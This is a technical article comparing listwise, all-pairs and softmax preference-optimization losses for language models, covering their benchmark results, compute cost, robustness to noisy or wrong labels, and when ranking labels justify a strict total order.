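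The best-against-worst pair is a harder control to beat because it uses the reward model's scores to pick the pair with the most contrast. On the 7B model, the group losses beat it by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On the 32B model, all pairs beat it by 1.2 points, softmax tied with it, and Margin scored lower. Leads of less than a point are hard to interpret, since the team tuned $\beta$ for each method on the smaller models and reported the better of two checkpoints.

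The gain on the 32B model was mostly in mathematics. The group losses raised the average maths score from 52.8 with a random pair to between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other benchmarks, three of the four group losses scored below the random pair's 59.0, and the fourth, all pairs, reached 59.5. The best-against-worst pair scored 59.4 on maths, so most of the maths gain didn't require a group loss.

In a second experiment, Qwen3 4B wrote eight answers to each maths problem during training, and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. Training on a random pair gave an average score of 45.7, compared with 46.6 for all pairs, 47.3 for softmax, and 47.6 for both Margin and MPO. The all-pairs loss came first on both Olmo models but last among the group losses here, so the experiments don't show which loss is best.

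#### The plateau

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size for Olmo 3 7B.

| Loss | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 45.4 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 49.4 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| All pairs | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 51.8 | 50.9 |

Training on a random pair gave a score of 48.5. The all-pairs loss added 2.1 points with four responses, another 1.1 with eight and another 0.3 with 16, while the number of preferred–dispreferred pairs rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Gains would shrink roughly like this if most of the later pairs repeated information, although Leng and colleagues also suggest that larger groups bring in more noise.

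The curve's first step may partly reflect better contrast between responses, since the rule for building groups takes them from the top and bottom of the scored list, whereas the single pair was random. Margin may start so low because all its runs used $\beta=15$, the value reported for groups of 16. Ordinary DPO scored only 43.3 with that $\beta$.

#### The added likelihood term

All these scores come from training with the added likelihood term. Without it, Olmo 3 7B trained on random pairs finished with an average of 45.6. The four group losses reached between 42.2 and 46.1 early in training, then fell to between 2.1 and 11.3 by the end, far below the model's starting score of 39.0. On Gemma without the term, every method finished below the model's starting score, and scores fell furthest with the group losses.

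The all-pairs loss averages over its pairs, so its total upward push at the start is 1/2, the same as for one pair. Larger pushes therefore can't explain the collapse under this loss. It may happen because averaging many pairs makes the gradient less noisy, so successive steps move the model further in the same harmful direction. In the experiment with Qwen3's own answers, models trained with the group losses scored 0.7 to 3.2 points lower without the term.

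The imitation term also complicates the comparison with single pairs, because it trains the model to imitate eight good responses in a group of 16 but only one in a single pair. Imitation alone did worse than DPO, but imitating more good responses may still have helped the groups outperform single pairs. A run that combined one random pair with imitation of all eight preferred responses would have separated the effect of imitation from that of the extra comparisons.

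### More responses, more preferred responses or a different loss

A developer who replaces a single pair of responses with a group may change the number of responses, the number of preferred responses and the loss at the same time. Experiments with recommender systems separate these changes better, because the developer can add items to either the preferred or the rejected side.

Chen, Tan and colleagues kept one preferred item and compared three ways of training a language model to pick the item a user chose next. The figures are percentages of correct picks.

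| Training | Music | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 dispreferred item | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, 3 dispreferred items in separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| S-DPO, 3 dispreferred items | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

The second row uses more dispreferred items than the first with the same loss, which added 2.5 points on books, 0.7 on music and nothing on films. The third row changes only the loss, and the softmax version gained a further 0.3 points on books, 0.6 on music and 3.2 on films, before rounding. The film figures are consistent with a test set of 95 users, in which case the softmax loss's largest lead, on films, is three users.

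The paper's headline result is much bigger, with S-DPO beating the best earlier recommender by a relative 11% to 47%. But on music recommendation, DPO with one dispreferred item already scored 63.4, compared with 45.1 for that recommender, so most of the improvement there didn't depend on using several dispreferred items.

On the music data, S-DPO kept improving as the number of dispreferred items rose from 1 to 15, whereas the gains from Leng and colleagues' larger groups levelled off after eight responses. Random songs differ in many ways, so extra songs may be less redundant than extra answers to the same question.

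Tang and Feng's results for language models show less benefit from extra dispreferred responses. With the Mallows loss and one preferred response, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 1.8 points when the set grew from two responses to three, and by another 0.7 points when it grew to five. The standard errors were about 1.7 points. After correction for length, sets of five did no better than pairs, and the win rate on Arena-Hard barely changed.

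*Mult-DPO* adds more preferred items. Its LiPO (BT) baseline is the all-pairs loss over every preferred and dispreferred item, without the list-based weights of LiPO-λ. The table gives the DCG of the first five recommendations as a percentage of the best possible, for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. BigRec only imitates preferred items.

| Method | Preferred items | Books, 0.5B | Films, 0.5B | Reddit, 0.5B | Books, 3B | Films, 3B | Reddit, 3B |
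|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | one | 3.9 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| S-DPO | one | 7.6 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| All pairs | several | 8.6 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Mult-DPO | several | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| BigRec | several, imitated | 7.8 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 12.3 |

The all-pairs loss with several preferred items beat S-DPO with one preferred item in every column, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, though the smallest leads are close to the standard errors. The two methods differ in both the loss and the number of preferred items. The extra preferred items are the likelier source of the gain, because Chen, Tan and colleagues found that separate pairs did no better than the softmax loss at equal numbers of dispreferred items.

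Mult-DPO and the all-pairs baseline use the same items, so the difference between them comes from the loss. That difference ranges from 0.3 points on films to 2.2 on Reddit, where each conversation has the most preferred items. This effect is larger than the one Leng and colleagues found on most of their models, perhaps because Mult-DPO's push towards equal scores suits a list of interchangeable recommendations.

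BigRec beat the all-pairs loss on films and Reddit at both model sizes. Training a model to imitate the extra preferred items may therefore provide much of their value, which makes it more plausible that the added likelihood term contributed to Leng and colleagues' results.

### What larger groups cost

How much compute an extra response adds, relative to the total, depends mainly on its length compared with the prompt's. In *Mult-DPO*, the prompt holds a user's history or a conversation and each candidate is a short title, so most of the tokens are in the shared prompt. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each title has 10, going from two candidates to 20 raises the total from 1,020 tokens to 1,200. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 1,000, going from two responses to 16 raises the total from 2,200 tokens to 16,200.

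The number of responses processed per prompt can depend as much on how the software handles pairs as on the loss. For a prompt with $n$ dispreferred items, Chen, Tan and colleagues count $2n$ responses for DPO and $n+1$ for S-DPO, or 30 and 16 when $n=15$. The saving comes from scoring the preferred item only once, which is also possible with an all-pairs loss, although they present it as an advantage of the softmax loss.

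Tang and Feng report that training took 1.5 hours with one pair per prompt and 3.5 hours with the Plackett–Luce top-2 loss on five responses. Training on the same labels split into seven separate pairs took 11.5 hours because, without that reuse, the model processed 14 responses per prompt instead of five.

Leng and colleagues measured three ways of computing the all-pairs loss on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Processing the whole group together is fast but often runs out of memory with large groups or long responses. Processing the pairs one at a time keeps memory use steady, but the time grows with the square of the group size. Their two-pass method avoids both problems, but its extra scoring pass makes each step somewhat slower. That pass adds about a third to the computation if a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

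Even with this method, a group of 16 takes roughly eight times as much computation as a pair from the same prompt. Leng and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, so training on groups also used more computation. They didn't test whether training on single pairs from eight times as many prompts would work as well.

Larger response sets save labels more clearly than they save computation. Tang and Feng's Mallows top-2 loss did about as well with roughly 40% of the prompts as DPO did with all of them. But it trained on five responses per prompt and DPO on two, so both runs processed about the same number of responses.

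*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) draws a similar distinction for labels that identify the best of $N$ responses. When human labels are scarce, a larger $N$ makes each label more useful, and the extra effort can be small if the best response is easy to spot. When a language model supplies cheap labels, a larger $N$ brings diminishing returns, and it is better to generate fewer responses per label and collect more labels.

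A knockout tournament finds the best of $N$ responses in $\log_2N$ rounds, rounded up, but the paper gives this as the maximum number of pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons. If the responses are equally good, the final label alone carries only as much information as 1.75 separately judged random pairs, and this figure never exceeds two for any $N$. A developer who finds the winner this way should therefore keep all seven results.

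## How the losses respond to wrong labels

A larger group of responses provides more comparisons but also more chances for a label to be wrong. The damage depends on the kind of error and how many terms of the loss use the wrong label.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose eight responses have a true order from first to eighth. Their labels can contain five kinds of error. In a flipped pair, one comparison is backwards and the rest are right. In a swap, two neighbours in a ranking change places. A wrong winner is a response placed first that isn't the best. A false negative is a response labelled dispreferred that is at least as good as the preferred one. The fifth kind is a steady bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

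| Error in a group of eight | All-pairs loss (28 terms) | One-versus-many softmax loss (1 term) | Complete-ranking loss (7 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped pair | 1 wrong term | wrong if it changes the winner | no valid ranking if the flip creates a cycle |
| Neighbours swapped | 1 wrong term | wrong only for the top two | 1 wrong term |
| Worst response moved to first | 7 wrong terms | wrong winner | 1 wrong term |
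| Best response moved to last | 7 wrong terms | wrong winner | 7 wrong terms |

The last two rows differ for the complete-ranking loss because it removes each response from the list once that response has been chosen. A response wrongly placed first therefore distorts only one choice, while a good response wrongly placed last stays in the denominator at every stage, and the loss lowers its score each time.

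The difference matters most once the model has learned the right order. Suppose the true order of the four programs is A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, and the model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in that order. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the misplaced program's score.

| Loss | C wrongly first: push on C | A wrongly last: push on A |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax | +0.97 | −0.64 |
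| Complete ranking | +0.97 | −2.44 |
| Sum of all six pairs | +2.56 | −2.56 |

The complete-ranking loss limits the harm when a response is wrongly ranked too high, but not when one is wrongly ranked too low. The all-pairs loss treats both errors the same way.

Under the complete-ranking loss, the effect of a swap also depends on where it occurs. When eight responses have equal scores, swapping the top two changes each one's push by only 1/7, while swapping the bottom two changes each push by 1. Under the sum of pairs, swapping any two adjacent responses changes each push by 1. If the lower places are the hardest to judge, as Tang and Feng suggest, the complete-ranking loss is most sensitive to swaps where wrong labels are most likely.

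A steady bias affects every loss in the same way. Suppose the better of two responses is half a point ahead, but the judge adds a point to the other for its length. Under Bradley–Terry, the judge then prefers the worse response 62% of the time, and more labels only reinforce the wrong order. Random label flips are less harmful. If 10% of labels flip at random, a response that should win 62% of the time still wins 60%, so a large dataset still shows the right order.

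### How errors add up

Suppose each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. To be ranked first, the best of eight responses must win all seven of its comparisons, which happens with probability $0.9^7\approx0.48$. All 28 pairs are labeled correctly with probability $0.9^{28}\approx0.05$.

| Responses | Best one wins all its pairs | Every pair is right | Expected wrong pairs |
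|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.1 of 1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.6 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 2.8 of 28 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.000003 | 12 of 120 |

An assumed error rate of 10% is not too high. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed about 73% of the time, as two independent labellers would if each were wrong on 16% of pairs.

The all-pairs loss doesn't need every pair to be right, so the third column makes it look worse than it is. On average, about 25 of its 28 terms still push the model in the right direction. A loss that uses a complete ranking relies on a wrong order unless every pair is right, although many of the errors would be harmless swaps.

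It is also unrealistic to assume independent errors in rankings. If errors were independent, any three responses would form a cycle 9% of the time, so a group of eight, which contains 56 trios, would have about five cycles. Rankings and sets of scores have no cycles, and with scores, one misjudged response can make all seven of its pairs wrong.

The Plackett–Luce model also has one random error per response. If the best response beats each of seven equal rivals 90% of the time, its exponentiated score is nine times each of theirs, so it comes first with probability 9/16, or 56%. If the errors in the seven comparisons were independent, it would come first 48% of the time. But when the best response misses first place under Plackett–Luce, it loses 1.6 comparisons on average, compared with 1.3 if the errors were independent.

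### Can the other comparisons outvote an error?

One argument for the all-pairs loss is that many correct comparisons can outweigh a wrong one. When every pair has one label, this loss orders responses by the number of comparisons they win. Suppose one flipped label makes the worst of eight responses beat the best. The best still has six wins and the worst has one, so the fitted order keeps them far apart.

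The vote corrects a wrong label only if the label contradicts other labels and at least two responses rank between the pair. A wrong label reverses the order of two neighbours, and it ties responses two places apart with the one between them.

If the judge ranks the worst of eight responses first, all seven pairs containing that response are wrong, but they are consistent with each other and with the rest of the ranking. Under the all-pairs loss, correct pairs can therefore outweigh wrong ones when each pair is judged separately, but not when the pairs all come from one ranking or one set of scores.

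The softmax loss and a pairwise loss averaged over the winner's pairs both limit the damage from any one prompt, since the gradient with respect to a wrong winner's score can't exceed 1 in magnitude. This limit is usually given as a reason to prefer the softmax loss, but it is an advantage only over pairwise losses that sum the pairs.

False negatives are a bigger problem for the softmax loss, because it pushes down hardest on the dispreferred responses with the highest scores. If the preferred response and six real negatives score 0 and a false negative scores 3, the false negative receives about 77% of the total downward push.

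| Loss | Push on the false negative | Push on each real negative | False negative's share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax | −0.74 | −0.04 | 77% |
| Sum of seven pairs | −0.95 | −0.50 | 24% |
| Mean of seven pairs | −0.14 | −0.07 | 24% |

The false negative also reduces the push on each real negative, which was 0.125 when all the scores were equal. False negatives often score highly because they tend to resemble the preferred response, so their scores rise with its score. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about recommendations, where negatives close to the chosen item are the riskiest to push down.

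Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the same weighting as a defence against noise. They prove that a dispreferred response's influence shrinks exponentially as its score falls, and conclude that the loss gives less weight to "low-scoring or noisy samples". The proof covers only low-scoring samples. A good response wrongly labelled as dispreferred usually has a high score, so the weighting amplifies the error.

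Which loss is safer depends on why a dispreferred response scores highly. If a reliable verifier has failed it, it is probably a real mistake and should receive most of the gradient. If an annotator chose one good answer over several other good ones, it is probably a false negative, and averaging over pairs does less harm.

### Correcting for random flips

Two common remedies change the DPO loss for a known rate of random flips, $\varepsilon$. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed:

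$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this loss is biased, meaning that its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their own version, rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

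The two remedies change the gradient in opposite directions. Compared with DPO, cDPO reduces the push on every pair by $\varepsilon$, and rDPO increases it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the pushes on the labelled winner are:

| Labelled winner's lead | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

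With an assumed flip rate of 10%, the push under cDPO reaches zero at a lead of $\log 9\approx2.2$ and then reverses, so the model never becomes very confident in any label. Under rDPO, the extra push from correct labels cancels the pull from flipped ones. If the truly better response leads by 3, nine labels in ten push the lead up by 0.17 and one pushes it down by 1.08. The average push is 0.05, which equals the push DPO would give with clean labels.

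This cancellation needs many labels. On a single pair, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the lead grows, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering it indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming bounded parameters. They also show that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are.

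Both methods assume that the label on an obvious comparison is as likely to be flipped as the label on a close one. In practice, the developer doesn't know the flip rate $\varepsilon$ and has to tune it. Neither method corrects for consistent bias in the labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four reviews for each opening, a sentiment classifier supplied the true order of the six pairs, and 40% of the labels were then flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The test favoured rDPO because the noise was exactly the kind it assumes. On a dialogue dataset, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, rDPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

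The same paper extends the correction to complete rankings. It assumes that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the observed ranking is random, with every wrong ranking equally likely. For eight responses, swapping two particular neighbours would then be as likely as reversing the whole list, and a wrong label would put the worst response above the best about half the time. Judges make many more small mistakes than large ones, so this correction fits rankings much less well than the pairwise version fits pairs.

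### Weighting or dropping doubtful comparisons

If the developer knows which labels are doubtful, the loss can give them less weight. Halving the weight of a term in the all-pairs loss halves its contribution to the gradient. Liu, Sun and colleagues propose similar weights for GraphDPO, ranging from 0 for a missing comparison to 1 for a confident one. They tested only the values 0 and 1, and left noisy human preferences to future work.

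A fractional weight is less effective inside a softmax. In the example with a false negative at 3, halving its weight in the denominator cuts its push only from 0.74 to 0.59. The weight would have to fall to about 0.2 to halve the push. Dropping the response works in either loss, but it removes a hard negative from training if the label was right.

Other methods infer which labels are doubtful during training. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO is vulnerable to flipped pairs and introduces Dr. DPO, in which a second constant, $\beta'$, controls the relative importance of pairs. The default value of 1 worked well in the paper's experiments, but other datasets may need a different value.

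*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sometimes reverses a pair's preference label. It compares the pair's implicit-reward gap with the recent average. It treats the label as probably correct if the gap is far above average and probably flipped if the gap is far below, and it treats the pair as a probable tie if the gap is near average. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, reversed DPO and a term that pulls the two responses' scores together. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the gaps carry no information until the model has learned something.

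In a comparison using the existing UltraFeedback labels, three models and seven benchmarks, label smoothing beat plain DPO in only 3 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. Dr. DPO beat it in 10. ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering, did so in 16, and PLC-DPO in 19. Correcting every label by the same amount therefore seems less useful on real data than judging pairs individually.

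PLC-DPO's weakness is that it uses the model being trained to check its own training labels. A correct label can look flipped when the pair is hard for the model. If the judge has a consistent bias, the model learns it, and the biased labels then look correct.

### Training against the worst ranking

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* corrects the complete-ranking loss without guessing which labels are wrong. It imagines an adversary who can move a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other ranking, and trains the model on the worst case:

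$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}(\text{ranking})$$

The loss is largest when the ranking sorts the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so finding the maximum doesn't require trying every ranking. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only one denominator, which is larger when the higher-scoring of the two comes later. Repeated swaps that move the higher-scoring response later therefore raise the loss until the list is in ascending order.

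With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, D and C, the observed ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C has a loss of 1.16, and the worst ranking, C ≻ D ≻ B ≻ A, has a loss of 7.16. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss weights these by 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 1.46. Widening the gaps between scores further lowers the loss for the observed ranking but raises it for the worst ranking, so the robust loss discourages overconfidence.

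For two responses, this method is ordinary DPO until the model agrees with the label, and DPO with label smoothing $\varepsilon=\rho$ after that. For longer lists, the adversary reverses the model's whole ranking, although real errors are more often swaps between similar responses. The method also applies the same $\rho$ to every prompt, however clear the label is.

The paper proves that training on a fixed dataset finds the minimum of the robust loss if the log-probabilities have a simple linear form. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. When the model generates its own responses during training, the paper proves only that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Both results are about how well training minimises the robust loss, so they don't show that the model recovers the true order from wrong labels.

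### The same noise in pairwise and listwise losses

There is little direct evidence on which loss best tolerates wrong labels. Two sets of experiments add the same noise to pairwise and listwise training, but neither compares the all-pairs, one-versus-many and complete-ranking losses on the same groups of responses.

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) used synthetic data to train small networks, of up to about 260,000 parameters, to give the best item in each group of four a high probability. The listwise loss was a softmax cross-entropy against a target distribution, as in InfoNCA. The pairwise figure in the table comes from the better of two versions trained relative to a reference model, as DPO normally is. The listwise figure also comes from the better of two versions.

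| Noise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs flipped | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 10% flipped | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| 20% flipped | 0.714 | 0.743 |
| Light noise on each item's score | 0.777 | 0.818 |
| Medium | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Heavy | 0.725 | 0.734 |

The listwise loss was ahead in every row, but its lead shrank from 0.041 to 0.009 as the noise on the scores grew. An error in an item's score affects all of that item's comparisons at once. Wang's headline improvement of up to 93% is over a pairwise loss without a reference model, so it is weak evidence about listwise training.

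The second set of experiments comes from *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* and uses language models trained on UltraFeedback's groups of four responses. A "near-tie" error swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and a "top-rank" error moves a lower response to first place. The figures are Kendall's τ on clean rankings, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 no relation and −1 a reversed order. The robust loss uses $\rho=0.05$.

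| Wrong training rankings | DPO, Qwen3 0.6B | Complete ranking, 0.6B | Robust, 0.6B | DPO, Qwen3 8B | Complete ranking, 8B | Robust, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
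| Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping nearly tied responses did little harm, even when it was done in every ranking. Putting the wrong response first in every ranking did far more harm, and in that case the complete-ranking loss clearly did better than DPO, probably because it also learned from the other three responses, which were still in the right order. The DPO baseline used chosen–rejected comparisons rather than the full ranking, so its lower score may be due more to the missing labels than to the loss.

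Single results in these experiments are unreliable. On Qwen2.5 7B, DPO scored 0.333 with clean labels and 0.365 with near-tie errors in 40% of the rankings, though the errors are very unlikely to have improved training. With 40% top-rank errors, the complete-ranking loss scored 0.203 higher than DPO on that model but only 0.019 higher on Qwen3 8B.

The robust correction beat the plain complete-ranking loss in all eight noisy conditions in the table, usually by less than 0.02, but scored 0.012 to 0.015 lower with clean labels. It is sensitive to $\rho$, and at $\rho = 0.10$ it did worse than the plain loss in seven of the eight noisy conditions. Two pairwise methods designed for the worst case give more weight to high-loss pairs. On Qwen3 8B, when every winner was wrong, they did worse than plain DPO, scoring −0.056 and −0.016. Mislabelled pairs tend to have high losses, so these methods can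 amplify the errors.

In another test, the models generated their own responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Without the correction, training on four responses instead of two lowered the win rate from 7.8% to 5.9% for the 0.6B model and from 25.0% to 23.8% for the 8B model. With the best $\rho$ for each list size, the win rate was higher with four responses than with two, at 10.5% versus 10.2% for the 0.6B model and 28.9% versus 27.7% for the 8B model. The percentages are consistent with about 256 test prompts, so these increases amount to one prompt for the 0.6B model and three for the 8B model.

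## When a strict total order over samples is justified

The complete-ranking loss needs a strict total order as its label, and almost any labels can be forced into one. The order is justified when four conditions hold:

- The labels use one criterion, or an agreed trade-off between several.
- The labels settle every pair, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons.
- The comparisons contain no cycles.
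- Neighbouring responses differ by more than the labeller's usual error.

The ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C of the four programs doesn't meet the conditions that justify a strict total order, because D doesn't rank above C on either the unit tests or the annotator's marks.

The last condition is harder to meet for longer lists, because small doubts about the order of neighbouring responses add up. The table gives the chance that an observed ranking matches the true order exactly, assuming that the responses are evenly spaced and rankings follow Plackett–Luce.

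| Chance that each response beats the next | Four responses | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 31% | 5% |
| 88% | 66% | 37% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% |

### Rankings by people and scores from a reward model

An annotator who writes out a full ranking can't produce a cycle, or a tie if the form doesn't allow ties. The result looks like a strict total order even if the annotator guessed at half of it. A developer can test the order by asking a second annotator to rank some of the same responses. InstructGPT's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the two annotators would probably disagree on many comparisons.

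Near-ties are likely to be a bigger problem than cycles. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people make inconsistent choices mostly between options of nearly equal value, and that serious violations are rare once the analysis allows for noisy answers. Human rankings therefore often support grouping responses into ranked layers, with close responses in the same layer.

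A reward model's scores automatically meet the first three conditions because they put all responses on one scale, rarely tie, and can't form a cycle. But the order may still be wrong. The fourth condition depends on the reward model's error, which a developer can estimate by scoring the responses with a second reward model.

Keeping only the comparisons with a large enough score gap usually leaves a partial order. For example, if three responses score 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, and the developer doesn't trust gaps below 0.5, the first response beats the third, but the second is too close to both to rank. As with programs B, C and D, this order doesn't fit into layers, and the partial-order likelihood reduces to a DPO loss on the one ranked pair. Dropping the small gaps never creates a cycle, because every remaining comparison ranks a higher score above a lower one.

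### Comparisons by AI judges

A language model that judges one pair at a time can produce cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers asked each question in four wordings, presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly.

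The analysis uses a rule that holds whenever choices come from one set of scores plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce all obey this rule. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single noisy ordering could explain. With the wording and order of presentation held fixed, they were significant in every combination.

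Choices can break the rule and still follow a consistent order, so the test is stronger evidence against these choice models than against a total order. But some violations were cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may mix several consistent orderings. Suppose a model uses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B equally often. Each ordering is free of cycles, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ordering.

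City populations have a true order, but it took the equivalent of almost five orderings to represent OLMo 3 7B's answers about them. Responses may therefore have a true order even when a judge compares them inconsistently, though the judge's comparisons are then a poor record of that order.

Ford and colleagues tested whether six models would give the same answer when questioned in different ways. Each model received a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. In one format, it estimated how much the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. In another, it saw two priced offers and estimated how much one price would have to change to make them equally attractive. These formats resemble scoring responses separately and comparing them side by side, although the experiment didn't involve judging responses.

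With 15 answers to each question, the two formats implied gaps that differed by more than sampling noise would explain in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. If judges of responses behave similarly, which response they prefer is more reliable than how much they prefer it. That would be a reason for caution with losses that use score gaps, such as LiPO-λ and InfoNCA.

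A developer can have an AI judge compare each pair several times, in both orders, and keep only the stable verdicts. If cycles remain, the all-pairs loss still has a minimum, but the partial-order loss is infinite because no ranking agrees with a cycle and the likelihood is therefore zero. The developer would have to remove a comparison to break the cycle before using the partial-order loss.

### One check or several

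A single pass-or-fail check sorts answers into at most two layers of tied answers. If four of eight answers pass, $4!\times4!=576$ strict total orders are consistent with the result, and the check gives no basis for choosing among them.

Using several checks gives more levels than using one, but rarely enough for a strict total order. Under Pareto dominance, one response ranks above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. With $n$ checks, a chain of such responses has at most $n+1$ levels, so a strict total order over $K$ responses needs at least $K-1$ checks. Ranking responses by the number of checks they pass has the same limit. With MBPP's three tests, that number ranges from 0 to 3, so a group of eight programs always contains ties.

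Yamashita and colleagues counted how often each type of order occurred in three sets of prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. IFM5 has up to five instructions per prompt, MulDimIF has up to eight, and MathIF combines up to three with a maths problem. The table gives the percentage of groups of each type before and after training with POLPO.

| Dataset and stage | All results identical | Ranked layers | Partial order that doesn't fit layers | Different results, no comparison |
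|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5, before | 52.1 | 38.8 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| IFM5, after | 84.7 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| MulDimIF, before | 25.1 | 43.5 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| MulDimIF, after | 88.9 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MathIF, before | 23.5 | 45.9 | 29.3 | 1.3 |
| MathIF, after | 47.2 | 41.1 | 11.5 | 0.3 |

The checks cannot put any of these groups in a strict total order, because they have fewer levels than there are responses. The first two datasets used 16 responses per prompt, but their checks allow at most six and nine levels, respectively. MathIF used eight responses per prompt and allows at most five levels. As the model improves during training, more groups consist entirely of ties, so a loss that needs a strict order must use more rankings that have no basis in the checks.

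Few groups initially lose all their comparisons when conflicting results are left unordered. Before training, 47.7% of IFM5 groups contained at least one comparison under Pareto dominance, the same share as under a rule that counts passed instructions. An all-or-nothing label gave a comparison in only 17.7%. More groups can lose all their comparisons as training continues. On APPS, the share of groups with a comparison fell from about 76% to 54% during POLPO training, while under GRPO with a pass-rate reward it stayed between 69% and 79%.

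### What tie-breaking teaches

A developer who still wants to use the complete-ranking loss has to break the ties. One way is to draw a new random order every time a prompt comes up. Suppose C and D are tied at the bottom of a ranking, and $d=s_D-s_C$. The push on D from that stage is $1-\sigma(d)$ if D is drawn first and $-\sigma(d)$ if C is, so the average is

$$\tfrac12-\sigma(d)$$

The average push on D's score is zero when the two scores are equal. If D's score is 2 higher than C's, the average push is −0.38, which moves D's score back towards C's. Random tie-breaking therefore teaches the model that the two responses are equally good, although the labels may only have failed to separate them. It also adds noise, because the pushes from the two possible orders differ by 1 whatever the scores are.

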